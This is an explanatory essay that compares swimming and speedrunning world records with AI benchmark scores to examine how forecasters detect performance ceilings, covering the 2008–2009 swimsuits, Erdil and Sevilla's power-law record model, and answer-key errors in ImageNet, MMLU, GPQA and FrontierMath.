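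The sports engineering blog Engineering Sport tracked the 25 fastest men in the 100 metres freestyle each year and found that their average time rose by about 0.75 seconds, or 1.6%, in 2010. Berthelot's group had found that men improved by a similar amount, 1.8%, across all events over 2008 and 2009. Some of the slowdown may again be due to the calendar, since 2010 had neither an Olympics nor a world championships in a 50-metre pool. Still, swimmers set 43 world records at a single meet in 2009 and only two more by December 2011.

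### How a suit makes a swimmer faster

At a steady speed, a swimmer's propulsion balances the drag of the water. Yuan (2026), in *Factors contributing to high-performance competitive swimsuits*, gives a standard model in which drag is A·v², where v is speed and A is a constant that depends on the swimmer's body and suit. The power needed to overcome it is drag times speed, or A·v³, so

v = (e·P / A)^(1/3)

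where P is the power the swimmer produces and e is the share of it that goes into moving forward. Because of the cube root, a swimmer needs roughly a 3% cut in drag to go 1% faster.

Speedo advertised that its full-body suits of 2000 reduced drag by 7.5% and saved 1 to 1.5 seconds per 100 metres. These claims are consistent, since 7.5% less drag would take 1.2 seconds off a 48-second race. But researchers who measured the drag on swimmers wearing the suit found a reduction of only 2%, which they could not distinguish from chance. If that 2% was real, it would have made swimmers 0.7% faster, saving a third of a second over 100 metres. That is almost exactly the gain the world's best men made in 2000. The match may be luck, but it shows how a laboratory study can be too small to detect an advantage that matters in competition.

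Swimmers face friction on the skin and suit, pressure drag, which depends mainly on the body's cross-section, and wave drag from the bow wave. According to Yuan, racing suits mostly reduce friction, with smoother and more water-repellent surfaces, and pressure drag, by squeezing the body into a narrower shape. Foster, James and Haake (2012), in *Influence of full body swimsuits on competitive performance*, suggested that the suits worked by reducing both the swimmer's cross-section and the drag coefficient. They also proposed that stiff suits tired swimmers in longer races with many turns, which would help explain why sprinters gained most.

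Researchers disagree most about buoyancy. A swimmer who floats higher has less body in the water, and Yuan describes the LZR as artificially buoyant. Trinidad Morales and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found some that reported extra buoyancy from high-speed suits and others that reported none. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different products, and several of the negative results concern textile suits from before 2008. Cortesi and colleagues, in *Passive drag reduction using full-body swimsuits*, compared rubber and textile full-body suits with ordinary briefs, and with briefs plus a float that lifts the legs. Drag fell when the legs were higher and the trunk flatter, and also with either full-body suit, so both posture and material mattered. They measured passive drag, the resistance on a body that is not swimming, and Yuan warns that such measurements may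 not carry over to racing.

In *Effect of fastskin suits on performance, drag, and energy cost of swimming*, Chatard and Wilson (2008) timed 14 competitive swimmers over six distances from 25 to 800 metres. The swimmers were 3.2% faster (± 2.4%) in the older full-body suits than in normal ones, more than three times the gain the world's best swimmers made when those suits arrived. Swimmers can feel which suit they have on, so some of the difference could be a placebo effect. Physiologists need to separate that from the suit's physical effect, but someone forecasting records does not, because both make times faster.

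### A curve with a step in it

The usual way to model a change of this kind is to add a *step change*, a sudden gain from new equipment or technique, to a smooth curve:

y(t) = f(t) − d·S(t)

Here y is the time in year t and f is the underlying curve, which might be an exponential or an S-curve. S is 1 in years when swimmers wear the new suit and 0 in other years, and d is the number of seconds the suit saves. When a new technique is permanent, S stays at 1 and the curve continues from a lower level. S returned to 0 in 2010, when the suits were banned.

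Before 2008, S is 0 in every year of the data, so d is always multiplied by zero, and a model in which the suit saves nothing fits those years as well as one in which it saves five seconds. More data from the same years or a better curve could not have helped Nevill and colleagues estimate d. The only clues lay outside the curve, in the new suit that had gone on sale in February 2008 and in the jump of 2000, when the men's 100 metres record fell by 0.8% in a few days after barely moving for six years.

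Leaving out the step causes a different error after the jump. Between March 2008 and July 2009, the men's 100 metres record fell from 47.84 to 46.91 seconds, a rate of 0.7 seconds a year. Extrapolating that rate would have given a record of about 38 seconds by 2022.

Foster and colleagues fitted a five-parameter model, including step changes, to the top 25 times of each year back to 1948. For men's freestyle they found gains of 0.9 to 1.4% from the suits of 2000, a further 1.5 to 3.5% from those of 2008, and up to 5.5% from the all-polyurethane suits of 2009. These percentages refer to a performance index, not to time, which is why they are larger than those of Berthelot's group. A 5.5% saving in time would be 2.6 seconds over 100 metres, far more than anyone gained.

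Olympic finals allow a rough version of the same calculation. *Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* (Anameriç, Cengizel and colleagues, 2026) lists the finalists' average time at each Games. In the men's 100 metres freestyle, a straight line fitted to the averages from 1992 to 2004 falls by 0.27 seconds per Games. The table extends that line and compares it with the actual times.

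| Games | Line from 1992–2004 | Finalists' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 48.48 | 47.77 | −0.71 |
| 2012 | 48.21 | 47.87 | −0.34 |
| 2016 | 47.93 | 47.96 | +0.03 |
| 2020 | 47.66 | 47.64 | −0.02 |
| 2024 | 47.39 | 47.54 | +0.15 |

The old trend line missed the 2008 final by a wide margin, with the finalists 0.71 seconds ahead of it, but it forecast the 2016 and 2020 finals almost perfectly. The line includes the smaller jump of 2000. Without that jump, its slope would be shallower and the later times would look better relative to it.

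The 2012 figure is harder to interpret. Berthelot's group had expected performances to fall back to about their 1999 level after the ban. In London the 100 metres finalists were still more than a second faster than those in Sydney in 2000, and only a tenth of a second slower than those in Beijing. In the men's 400 metres, by contrast, the finalists lost most of the gains made between 2004 and 2008, and did not match the Beijing average again until 2024. The group had noted that new starting blocks would offset some of the loss. Better starts help relatively more in a short race, which could explain the difference between the two events but does not prove the cause.

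### The records after the ban

César Cielo of Brazil swam the 46.91 in Rome, in a suit that covered him from neck to ankle. World Aquatics (2024) notes that the record lasted longer than any other in the event since the first in 1905, including those that stood through the world wars. David Popovici of Romania, aged 17, broke it thirteen years and two weeks later, swimming 46.86 in the same pool on 13 August 2022. Pan Zhanle of China then swam 46.80 in February 2024 and 46.40 at the Paris Olympics that July. The 46.40 was still the record in August 2026.

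Pan's time is 3.0% faster than the record that stood when Nevill and colleagues published, and he swam it in a textile suit, so the plateau they saw was not a capability ceiling even for swimmers without polyurethane. Their other main finding, that women's record speeds had stayed at about 0.9 of men's, has held up well. In June 2026 Marrit Steenbergen of the Netherlands lowered the women's 100 metres record to 51.68, also 3.0% faster than the 2007 record, and the ratio is still 0.90.

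In 2011, Engineering Sport used the gap between the best freestyle times of 2009 and 2011 to estimate how long swimmers would need to beat the 2009 times. The men's records from 50 to 800 metres have turned out as follows.

| Men's freestyle | Record from 2009 | Estimated wait from 2011 | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20.91 | 10–14 years | Beaten in March 2026 |
| 100 m | 46.91 | 1–8 years | Beaten in August 2022 |
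| 200 m | 1:42.00 | 8–9 years | Still standing |
| 400 m | 3:40.07 | 4–10 years | Beaten in April 2025 |
| 800 m | 7:32.12 | 5–17 years | Still standing |

The records at 50, 100, 200 and 400 metres all outlasted their estimates. Cameron McEvoy of Australia, whose previous best was 21.06 according to World Aquatics, broke the 50 metres record by only 0.03 seconds. Forecasters made opposite mistakes about the same event within four years. Nevill's university underestimated progress because it could not foresee the suits, and Engineering Sport overestimated it once the suits had gone.

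Women broke their suit-era records sooner than men did. The women's 100 metres record from Rome lasted seven years, and the men's lasted thirteen. On 5 July 2026 the Canadian Summer McIntosh swam the 200 metres butterfly in 2:01.65 and broke the last women's record from the suit era, according to Reuters' *Swimming-Canada’s McIntosh takes down last women’s ‘supersuit’ world record* (2026). Five of the 40 records in 50-metre pools still dated from that era, all of them men's. One likely reason for the difference is that the polyurethane suits of 2009 had helped women less. Another is that the ban took more away from men, who now race bare-chested, while women's suits can still compress the torso.

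The list of surviving records is not enough to show how much the suits helped, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Yuan argues that a few records have lasted because the suits gave an advantage too large for more than 15 years of better training to overcome. Trinidad Morales and colleagues suggest that later swimmers disproved the suits' supposed benefits by beating most of the records. But a record can also last because the swimmer was exceptional, and later swimmers can beat it because they have improved, however much the suit helped. The rise in average times in 2010 is better evidence, because it covers 25 swimmers and the rules changed for all of them at once.

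### Suits and the testing of AI

Stopwatches worked equally well before, during and after the suits, so there was never a measurement ceiling, but the conditions under which officials timed races changed. A time from 2009 reflects both the swimmer and the suit, and the suit's contribution became clear only after the ban.

In AI testing, the suit corresponds to whatever developers add around a model. They can give it tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. They can build scaffolding, which is software that divides up a task, passes results back to the model and lets it try again. They can also allow more computing per question, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Any of these can make a score jump even if the model is the same.

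Testers can measure how much the additions contribute without a ban, by running a model with and without them. They can also test an old model with new tools, whereas swimming officials cannot retest a past champion in a newer suit. Suppose an old model scores 40% on a test without tools and 55% with them, and a new model scores 50% without and 75% with. A chart of the best published scores might show only a jump from 40% to 75%. The four results show that the new model scores 10 points higher than the old one without tools, and that tools add 15 points to the old model's score but 25 to the new one's.

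The comparison with swimming begins to fail here, because 10 of the 35 points can't be credited to the model alone or the tools alone. Developers train newer models to use tools and to reason at length, so a model and its tools are much harder to separate than a swimmer and a suit. The same difficulty applies to the jump in ARC-AGI scores that followed the arrival of reasoning models after years of low scores, because those models combined new training with far more computing per question.

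AI tests also differ from swimming races in purpose. FINA wanted races to compare swimmers, so it had good reason to remove the suits' contribution. People who use AI at work get the model together with its tools, so a gain from better tools is real progress for them. Forecasters should count that gain when predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but to judge whether models themselves are still improving, they should compare scores obtained with the same tools and budget. No federation enforces this in AI. Developers can also keep increasing the budget for as long as someone will pay, whereas the suits already reached from neck to ankle and could cover little more of the body.

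## Speedrunning records and the first record model for AI benchmarks

The 2008 forecast of Olympic limits relied on about 22 world records per event. Video games have produced much longer series of records. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and the website speedrun.com has ranked their times since 2014. They compete in categories with different rules. In "any%" runs, players only have to reach the end and may use any route and any glitch (programming error), while glitches are banned in "glitchless" runs.

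Players of *Super Mario Bros.* (Nintendo, 1985) know almost exactly how fast a run in the any% category can be. Some of them build tool-assisted runs, in which software plays back a prepared list of button presses frame by frame, so human reflexes don't matter. The fastest tool-assisted run that follows the rules for human players takes 4:54.265. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished in 4:54.299. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) puts the gap at 33 milliseconds, or two video frames.

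| Date | Record | Gap to the tool-assisted time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 4:59.690 | 5.4 s |
| March 2014 | 4:58.092 | 3.8 s |
| October 2017 | 4:56.528 | 2.3 s |
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | 0.68 s |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | 0.37 s |
| December 2025 | 4:54.415 | 0.15 s |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | 0.03 s |

When the result is a time, a capability ceiling is a floor, a time that nobody can beat. Players set three records between June and October 2026, when the floor was at most a tenth of a second away, so frequent records don't mean that a limit is distant. The estimated floor can also drop as players learn more about the game. In April 2016 the record holder, darbian, ran 4:57.260 and thought he had reached his potential. That September a glitch hunter published a reliable way to perform a trick that only software had seemed able to do, and by October 2017 darbian had cut another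 0.73 seconds from his time.

AI benchmarks have no tool-assisted run to compare with, so forecasters have tried to infer the limit from the records alone. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They wanted to forecast benchmark scores and learn how often progress comes in sudden jumps, which matters to the debate over whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. But benchmarks use many different measures, and the longest series they had contained only 14 successive best results. They therefore developed their method on speedruns, which are all measured in seconds, before applying it to AI. Their data covered every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022, a total of 25 categories and 1,731 records.

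### Records from chance alone

The simplest record model treats every attempt as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The players never improve, but they keep trying, and now and then somebody gets lucky. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, sets out the theory. After n attempts, each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. The expected number of records is then

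1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

which is about 3 for 10 attempts, 7.5 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million.

By the same argument, after n attempts the chance that the next k set no record is n/(n + k), because this happens only if the best of all n + k is among the first n. The chance is 50% when k equals n, so after a thousand attempts, the next thousand are as likely as not to pass without a record. The average wait for a new record is infinite, because the probability of a long wait falls too slowly with its length for the average to converge.

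How often records occur doesn't depend on whether scores have a maximum. Suppose one player's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another's follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. Both players set records at the same declining rate, but the size of the improvements differs. On average, each new record halves the first player's distance from 1, while the second player's records rise by the same amount every time, however rare they become.

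A long wait for a new record is therefore no evidence of a ceiling. Shrinking improvements are better evidence but not proof, because improvements also shrink when scores follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit either.

In athletics, chance explains a good deal. *Statistics of records* found true improvement in only 20 to 50% of the disciplines with world records that it examined. In 2022 Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom built a Bayesian version of the model to forecast athletics records. Historians of a sport usually have the record series but not the failed attempts, and the method makes use of the failures anyway. If f is the probability density of a single attempt and F(r) is the chance that an attempt falls short of the record r, the likelihood of a whole series is

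(product of f(r) over the periods with a new record) × (product of F(r) over the periods without one)

Each period without a new record is thus evidence that the standing record is hard to beat. The method is Bayesian, so it keeps every distribution that fits the series reasonably well and weights each by its plausibility. Its forecasts therefore account for both luck and uncertainty about the athletes.

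Speedruns don't fit this model if players make attempts at a constant rate. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the number of attempts needed to reach each successive record then grows by a factor of about e, or 2.7, so the gaps between records grow too. The observed gaps were constant or grew slowly in both speedrunning and AI benchmarks. Every speedrunning category in their data also had at least 50 records, which by the formula above would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, far more than players have made.

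So the attempts must have become more frequent or better. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that attempts become more frequent in technology because new ideas combine with old ones. N ideas allow 2^N combinations, so the number of things to try grows exponentially, which is enough to keep records coming at a steady pace. Erdil and Sevilla object that a model in which both the distribution and the rate of attempts can vary freely will fit any record series, so a good fit doesn't explain the records.

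The second explanation, improving players, also has a simple mathematical form. In what Wergen calls the linear drift model, the average result rises by a fixed amount c with each attempt. For one convenient distribution, the Gumbel, the chance that the nth attempt is a record is

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

With a drift of c = 0.1, the thousandth attempt has a 9.5% chance of being a record, and the chance stays at about that level for later attempts. Without drift, the thousandth attempt has a 0.1% chance. A steady stream of records is therefore a sign of steady improvement or growing effort, but the dates of the records are not enough to tell which.

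Sevilla's *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* (2021) found that extrapolating records by date did no better than assuming no improvement. Extrapolating by the number of earlier records did better, and Sevilla suspected that this number tracks how many runs players have made. The 2023 model therefore numbers the records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and mostly ignores their dates.

### The power law and the exponent β

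Let R_t be the tth record time in a category. The model for the size of the next improvement is

ln ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β·ln t + noise

The quantity ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) is close to the percentage improvement when the improvement is small. Without the noise, it follows the power law A·t^β, where A = e^α. A sets the size of the first improvement, and β, which is negative, sets how quickly later ones shrink. With β = −1, the tenth improvement is a tenth of the first. Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes they come from a normal distribution shared by all categories, so estimates for a category with few records also draw on data from the others.

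Whether the records approach a floor depends on whether all the future improvements add up to a finite amount. If t varies smoothly, the model becomes

d(ln R)/dt = −A·t^β

and integrating from the first record to the Tth gives

ln R_T = ln R_1 − A·(T^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1)

If β is below −1, the exponent β + 1 is negative and T^(β+1) shrinks to zero as records accumulate. The record then approaches a floor at

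R_1·e^(A/(β+1))

If β is above −1, T^(β+1) grows without limit and the record time approaches zero. At exactly −1, the record time also approaches zero, but very slowly. Similarly, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any number, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, whose terms shrink faster, never passes 1.65.

Erdil and Sevilla published two fits to speedrun records. The first used the opening ten records in each category and gave average values of α = −2.03 and β = −1.30. These give A = 0.131 and A/(β + 1) = −0.44, so the floor is e^(−0.44), or 64%, of the first record time. The second fit used the first fifty records of the same 25 categories and gave α = −2.48 and β = −0.93, which implies no floor. The table shows the record as a percentage of the first one under each fit, ignoring noise.

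| Record number | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 74% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 15% |
| Limit | 64% | 0% |

The two fits nearly match at the tenth record but have completely different limits. The 64% floor is approximate. Adding the improvements one at a time instead of integrating gives 59%, and the noise would lower it further, because an unusually large improvement raises the total by more than an unusually small one lowers it.

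The early fit's 95% interval for the average β was also too narrow. It ran from −1.51 to −1.08, which excluded both −1 and the later estimate of −0.93. The later interval, −1.01 to −0.86, just includes −1. Based on each fit's estimated spread across categories, about four in five categories had a floor on the early data, and about one in four on the later data.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the first records in a category are easy to beat. Sevilla had warned that the opening time often just belongs to whoever first thought of submitting a run. When large early gains are followed by ordinary ones, the gains seem to decline steeply, but the decline looks less steep as more ordinary gains come in. New glitches would also make it look less steep. A forecaster who had only the first ten records would have predicted a limit, and over the next forty the players would have improved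 faster than she expected, as marathon runners did after 2008.

The later fit can't hold forever either, because every speedrun has a minimum possible time above zero. A β above −1 only means that the improvements so far have not shrunk fast enough to reveal that minimum. Erdil and Sevilla accept that they can't tell from values so close to −1 whether the typical category is near its minimum.

The model is more useful for predicting the next few records. Fitted to the first ten records in each category, it forecast the sizes of 1,481 later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, against 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. On the L² error, which gives large misses more weight, its relative advantage was much smaller (3.20% against 3.33%) because most of the error came from a few big jumps that no method predicted. With a simple model of timing added, it also predicted what the record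 would be eight weeks later, with an L² error of 3.17% against 3.99%.

### From speedruns to AI benchmarks

For AI, Erdil and Sevilla collected results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that listed published benchmark scores. They kept measures that run from 0 to 100%, which gave 435 benchmarks and 1,552 improvements on the previous best. They expressed every score as an error rate, so that lower was better, and converted the rates to logits. Cutting errors from 20% to 15%, for example, is a gain of 0.35 logits. The model then has the same shape as before:

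ln(logit(R_t) − logit(R_{t+1})) = α + β·ln t + noise

The record model was fitted to the 254 benchmarks with at least four results, with the last improvement on each held back. The average β was −0.57, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.46, well above −1. At the average coefficients, an error rate that starts at 20% falls to 9.8% by the tenth record and 1.1% by the hundredth, and never reaches a floor.

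The power law predicted held-out improvements with an L² error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no change. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that benchmarks were generally far from their best possible scores, whereas speedruns were arguably close to their best possible times. Epoch AI's online summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, states that benchmarks "aren't close to saturation".

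They also used the noise to estimate how often large jumps in progress occur. Its standard deviation was about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so 95% of improvements should fall in a range whose top is about 55 times its bottom. Improvements ten times larger than the recent ones should happen about once in fifty records. A jump like the one polyurethane suits brought to swimming would be consistent with the model, but the model can't predict when one will happen.

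The prediction result is real, but it is weak evidence about ceilings because every held-out value was an improvement, so a forecast of no change was certain to be wrong. The test measures how well the model predicts the size of an improvement that is known to have happened. It cannot distinguish a benchmark whose scores have stopped rising for good from one that is still improving, because the stalled benchmark's last improvement would only be older.

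The conclusion also depends on the choice of formula. Erdil and Sevilla tried a version in which improvements decay exponentially, with t in place of ln t, and its error was 17.3%, almost the same as the power law's. They wrote that they had too little data to decide between the two. The exponential version always implies a finite limit, because improvements that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total.

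The average benchmark in the fit had 3.8 improvements, and even four can be too few to show whether the error rate will approach zero. In one invented series, improvements follow the average power law and come to 0.213, 0.143, 0.114 and 0.096 logits. In another, each improvement is 23% smaller than the one before, giving 0.200, 0.154, 0.119 and 0.091 logits. If both benchmarks start at a 20% error rate and these patterns continue, the first will approach zero and the second will never get below 9.5%. No forecaster could tell the two series apart from these four improvements, because noise routinely makes an improvement three times larger or smaller than expected.

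The exponential form may eventually take over. Erdil and Sevilla discuss the possibility that speedrunners begin with far more effort available than an easy early record requires. Progress would then follow a power law until that surplus ran out, and an exponential afterwards. An equation of this kind fit the speedruns so poorly that they doubted the explanation. But they did not know whether AI benchmarks begin with a similar surplus, so it is unclear whether speedruns are a good guide to them.

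### An error floor above zero

The logit scale also assumes that a perfect score is possible, because logits have no end point and the model always leaves room for another improvement. Answer-key errors and other factors can keep the lowest achievable error rate above zero. Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks to have such a floor and expected progress to slow as scores approached it, but they argued that the data showed no sign of this slowdown yet.

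The β test can miss a measurement ceiling in a case like world A of the opening example, where ability rises steadily while part of the answer key is wrong. Here, 10% of the key is wrong. The best system starts at 50% accuracy on the questions with correct answers in the key and gains half a logit with each new record. The measured error rate is 10% plus nine-tenths of the true error rate.

| Record | True error rate | Measured error rate | Measured gain, in logits |
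|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 55.0% | – |
| 2 | 37.8% | 44.0% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 34.2% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 26.4% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 20.7% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 7.6% | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 14.3% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1.8% | 11.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 0.06 |

A power law fitted to the first four gains has a β of −0.23, which suggests that the benchmark has a lot of room left for improvement. Fitted to all nine gains, β is −0.82. This is still above −1, so the fit implies no floor, even though the measured error rate is now one point above a floor it can never pass. The gains shrink slowly at first and then very fast, whereas a power law shrinks fast at first and then slowly, so a straight line fitted to the logarithms understates how sharply the later gains fall. A β above −1 is therefore weak evidence that a measurement ceiling is far off, especially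 when the series is short.

### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that systems must sort into 1,000 classes, was almost certainly among the 435 benchmarks, since its accuracy records were among the best known on Papers with Code. By 2021 the best system scored 90.9%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement on a logit scale. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which also drew on Papers with Code, gave ImageNet as its example of continuous growth. Scores had already flattened on UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in video, while on the PROTEINS benchmark they had stood still and then risen in a burst. An average β for 254 benchmarks can hide all three patterns.

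Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the classes. A system that labelled every image correctly would therefore score at most about 88% on the original labels, and probably less, because in images with several objects it might name a different one from the annotator.

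The best system of 2021 had already passed 88%, and at least three points of its score must have come from matching wrong labels. It probably learned these errors from its training images, which had labels of the same kind. A system trained on such labels can pick up the annotators' habits along with the names of the objects.

Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised the accuracy of systems trained in the usual way, on labelled images, by at most 1.2%, but raised that of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6%. The flawed original labels had marked some of the general-purpose models' correct answers as wrong. This set a lower ceiling on those models' scores, so a chart of the best scores would have understated their accuracy.

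Wrong labels matter most for the most accurate models, which make few other errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, examined the five most accurate models on a set of images drawn partly from ImageNet. Between 42% and 48% of their errors were on images the audit had flagged as mislabelled, so nearly half of their apparent room for improvement may have come from faulty labels.

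So the claim that benchmarks were far from saturation was wrong about the best-known image benchmark, at least for a system that answers honestly. Erdil and Sevilla were describing benchmarks in general, and one counterexample does not refute an average. But ImageNet's record series could not have revealed the error, because it was still rising in 2021. People found the error by examining the photographs. Auditing a benchmark's answer key does roughly what a tool-assisted run does for *Super Mario Bros.*, by estimating the best possible result without using the records. Both estimates can change. The tool-assisted time fell by a frame in 2019, and Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label ImageNet correctly in one pass, because annotators discover many of the errors, and many of the problems with the class definitions, only as they work.

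## MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath: exams that ran out of room

Language models are tested on exams whose answer keys contain mistakes, much like ImageNet's wrong labels. Three of these exams, MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath, have shaped most discussions of how fast AI is improving.

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and virology. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, covers biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. Skilled non-experts with web access got about a third of its questions right. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, its hardest 198 questions. Both tests are multiple-choice, with four options per question.

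FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The model has to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a large whole number, so guessing almost never works.

### The highest honest score

Suppose that a share e of an exam's questions have a faulty key, and that a perfect solver happens to match the key on a share m of those. Its score is then

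(1 − e) + e·m

The value of m depends on the type of fault. If the right answer is B and the key lists C, a perfect solver always loses the point, so m is 0. If two options are right and the key lists only one, the solver picks the listed option about half the time, so m is about a half. If no option is right, a blind pick among four matches the key a quarter of the time, so m is a quarter. If e is 6.5%, the highest honest score is 93.5% when m is 0 and 95.1% when m is a quarter.

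The same arithmetic corrects the scores of imperfect systems. A system that answers a share a of the sound questions correctly scores (1 − e)·a + e·m. If e is 6.5% and m is 0, a system that scores 90% got 96.3% of the sound questions right, and errors in the key account for 6.5 of the ten points it lost. A system can beat the honest maximum only by reproducing the key's mistakes, as the best image classifiers did on ImageNet.

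To estimate e, auditors draw a random sample of questions and ask experts to answer them without seeing the key. They then investigate every disagreement, since the expert may be wrong. Auditors can save work by checking only the questions that strong AI systems seem to get wrong, but this misses any question on which the systems and the key share a mistake, so it gives a lower bound on e.

In the main audit of MMLU, from 2024, Aryo Gema of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues re-annotated 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error. A simple random sample of that size would have a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. Error rates varied widely by subject, and the team found faults in 57% of the virology questions it checked. Some answer keys listed the wrong option, and other questions had several right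 options or none, so m for MMLU is above 0.

When Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, they had other experts in the same field answer each question. These experts agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognised in hindsight. GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that both checking experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. The first condition removes most wrong keys, but the second favours them, because even someone who reasons correctly will be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key. Diamond's error rate should therefore be much lower than that of the full set, but the 2023 check does not provide a figure for it.

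### Ceilings fitted to seven points

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated ceilings for both tests from scores alone, using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For each of five tests, Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the series of record scores. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped like the logistic, but it is steepest at 37% of its asymptote instead of 50%, so it takes longer to level off.

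Krakauer chose among the three with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2·ln(likelihood), where k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better, so the AIC favours a close fit with few parameters.

| Test | Points in series | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Asymptote of best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
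| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | None (line) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | None (line) |

The asymptote for HumanEval is above 100%, which is impossible. Krakauer interprets it as a sign that scores on that test had not yet saturated. It also shows how large the errors in these fits can be, because a curve fitted to ten points overshot the true maximum by at least four percentage points.

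For MMLU, the AIC values favour the logistic curve over a straight line by less than two to one. For GPQA Diamond they favour it by about 600 to one, which is good evidence that progress had slowed. But a Gompertz curve fits the GPQA scores almost exactly as well and usually implies a higher ceiling.

Even those odds are too generous, because the AIC assumes plenty of data. The standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. With the size of the noise counted as a parameter, k is five for the S-curves and three for the line. The correction adds 60 to the logistic curve's AIC and 8 to the line's for MMLU, and 30 and 6 for GPQA, which reverses the choice on both benchmarks. These reversals mean that seven or eight points are too few to pin down a four-parameter curve, not that the line is right, since scores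 cannot go past 100%. Krakauer describes conclusions from such small samples as provisional.

Krakauer's 94% ceiling for MMLU would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing alongside the 2024 audit, which implies a highest honest score between 93.5% and about 95%. The audit used only the questions and Krakauer used only the progress curve, so an error in one estimate would not have carried over to the other. If the models had instead reached the limit of their own ability, it would be a coincidence for that limit to fall within a point or so of the one set by the answer key. MMLU therefore has a well-supported measurement ceiling. The fit adds less support than it may seem, though, because an asymptote fitted to a flattening series usually lands just above the latest scores.

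GPQA Diamond has no comparable second estimate. A ceiling of 92% would mean that about 16 of the 198 questions were out of reach, but OpenAI reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. The difference is only two or three questions, too few to refute the fit. Scores may not yet have reached a limit set by either the answer key or the models' abilities.

Saturated tests can also mislead researchers who use them for other purposes. Krakauer mainly asked whether a model that does well on one test does well on the others, as people tend to. Across four tests, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as newer models were trained to reason at length and to use tools. But when every model is near the top of a test, most of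 the remaining differences are due to chance, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. The common factor could therefore explain less even if the models were improving evenly, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

### FrontierMath's faulty problems

Epoch AI created FrontierMath because older mathematics tests could no longer separate the leading models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems and that the best models scored below 2% in November 2024. It also reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to remain too hard for AI for several years.

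The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch, AI models had solved only three Tier 4 problems across all attempts, partly by relying on correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

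By spring 2026, progress on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 seemed to be slowing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 52.4% for its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro. Because the top models scored close together and well below the maximum, anyone relying on the chart would have concluded that progress had stalled.

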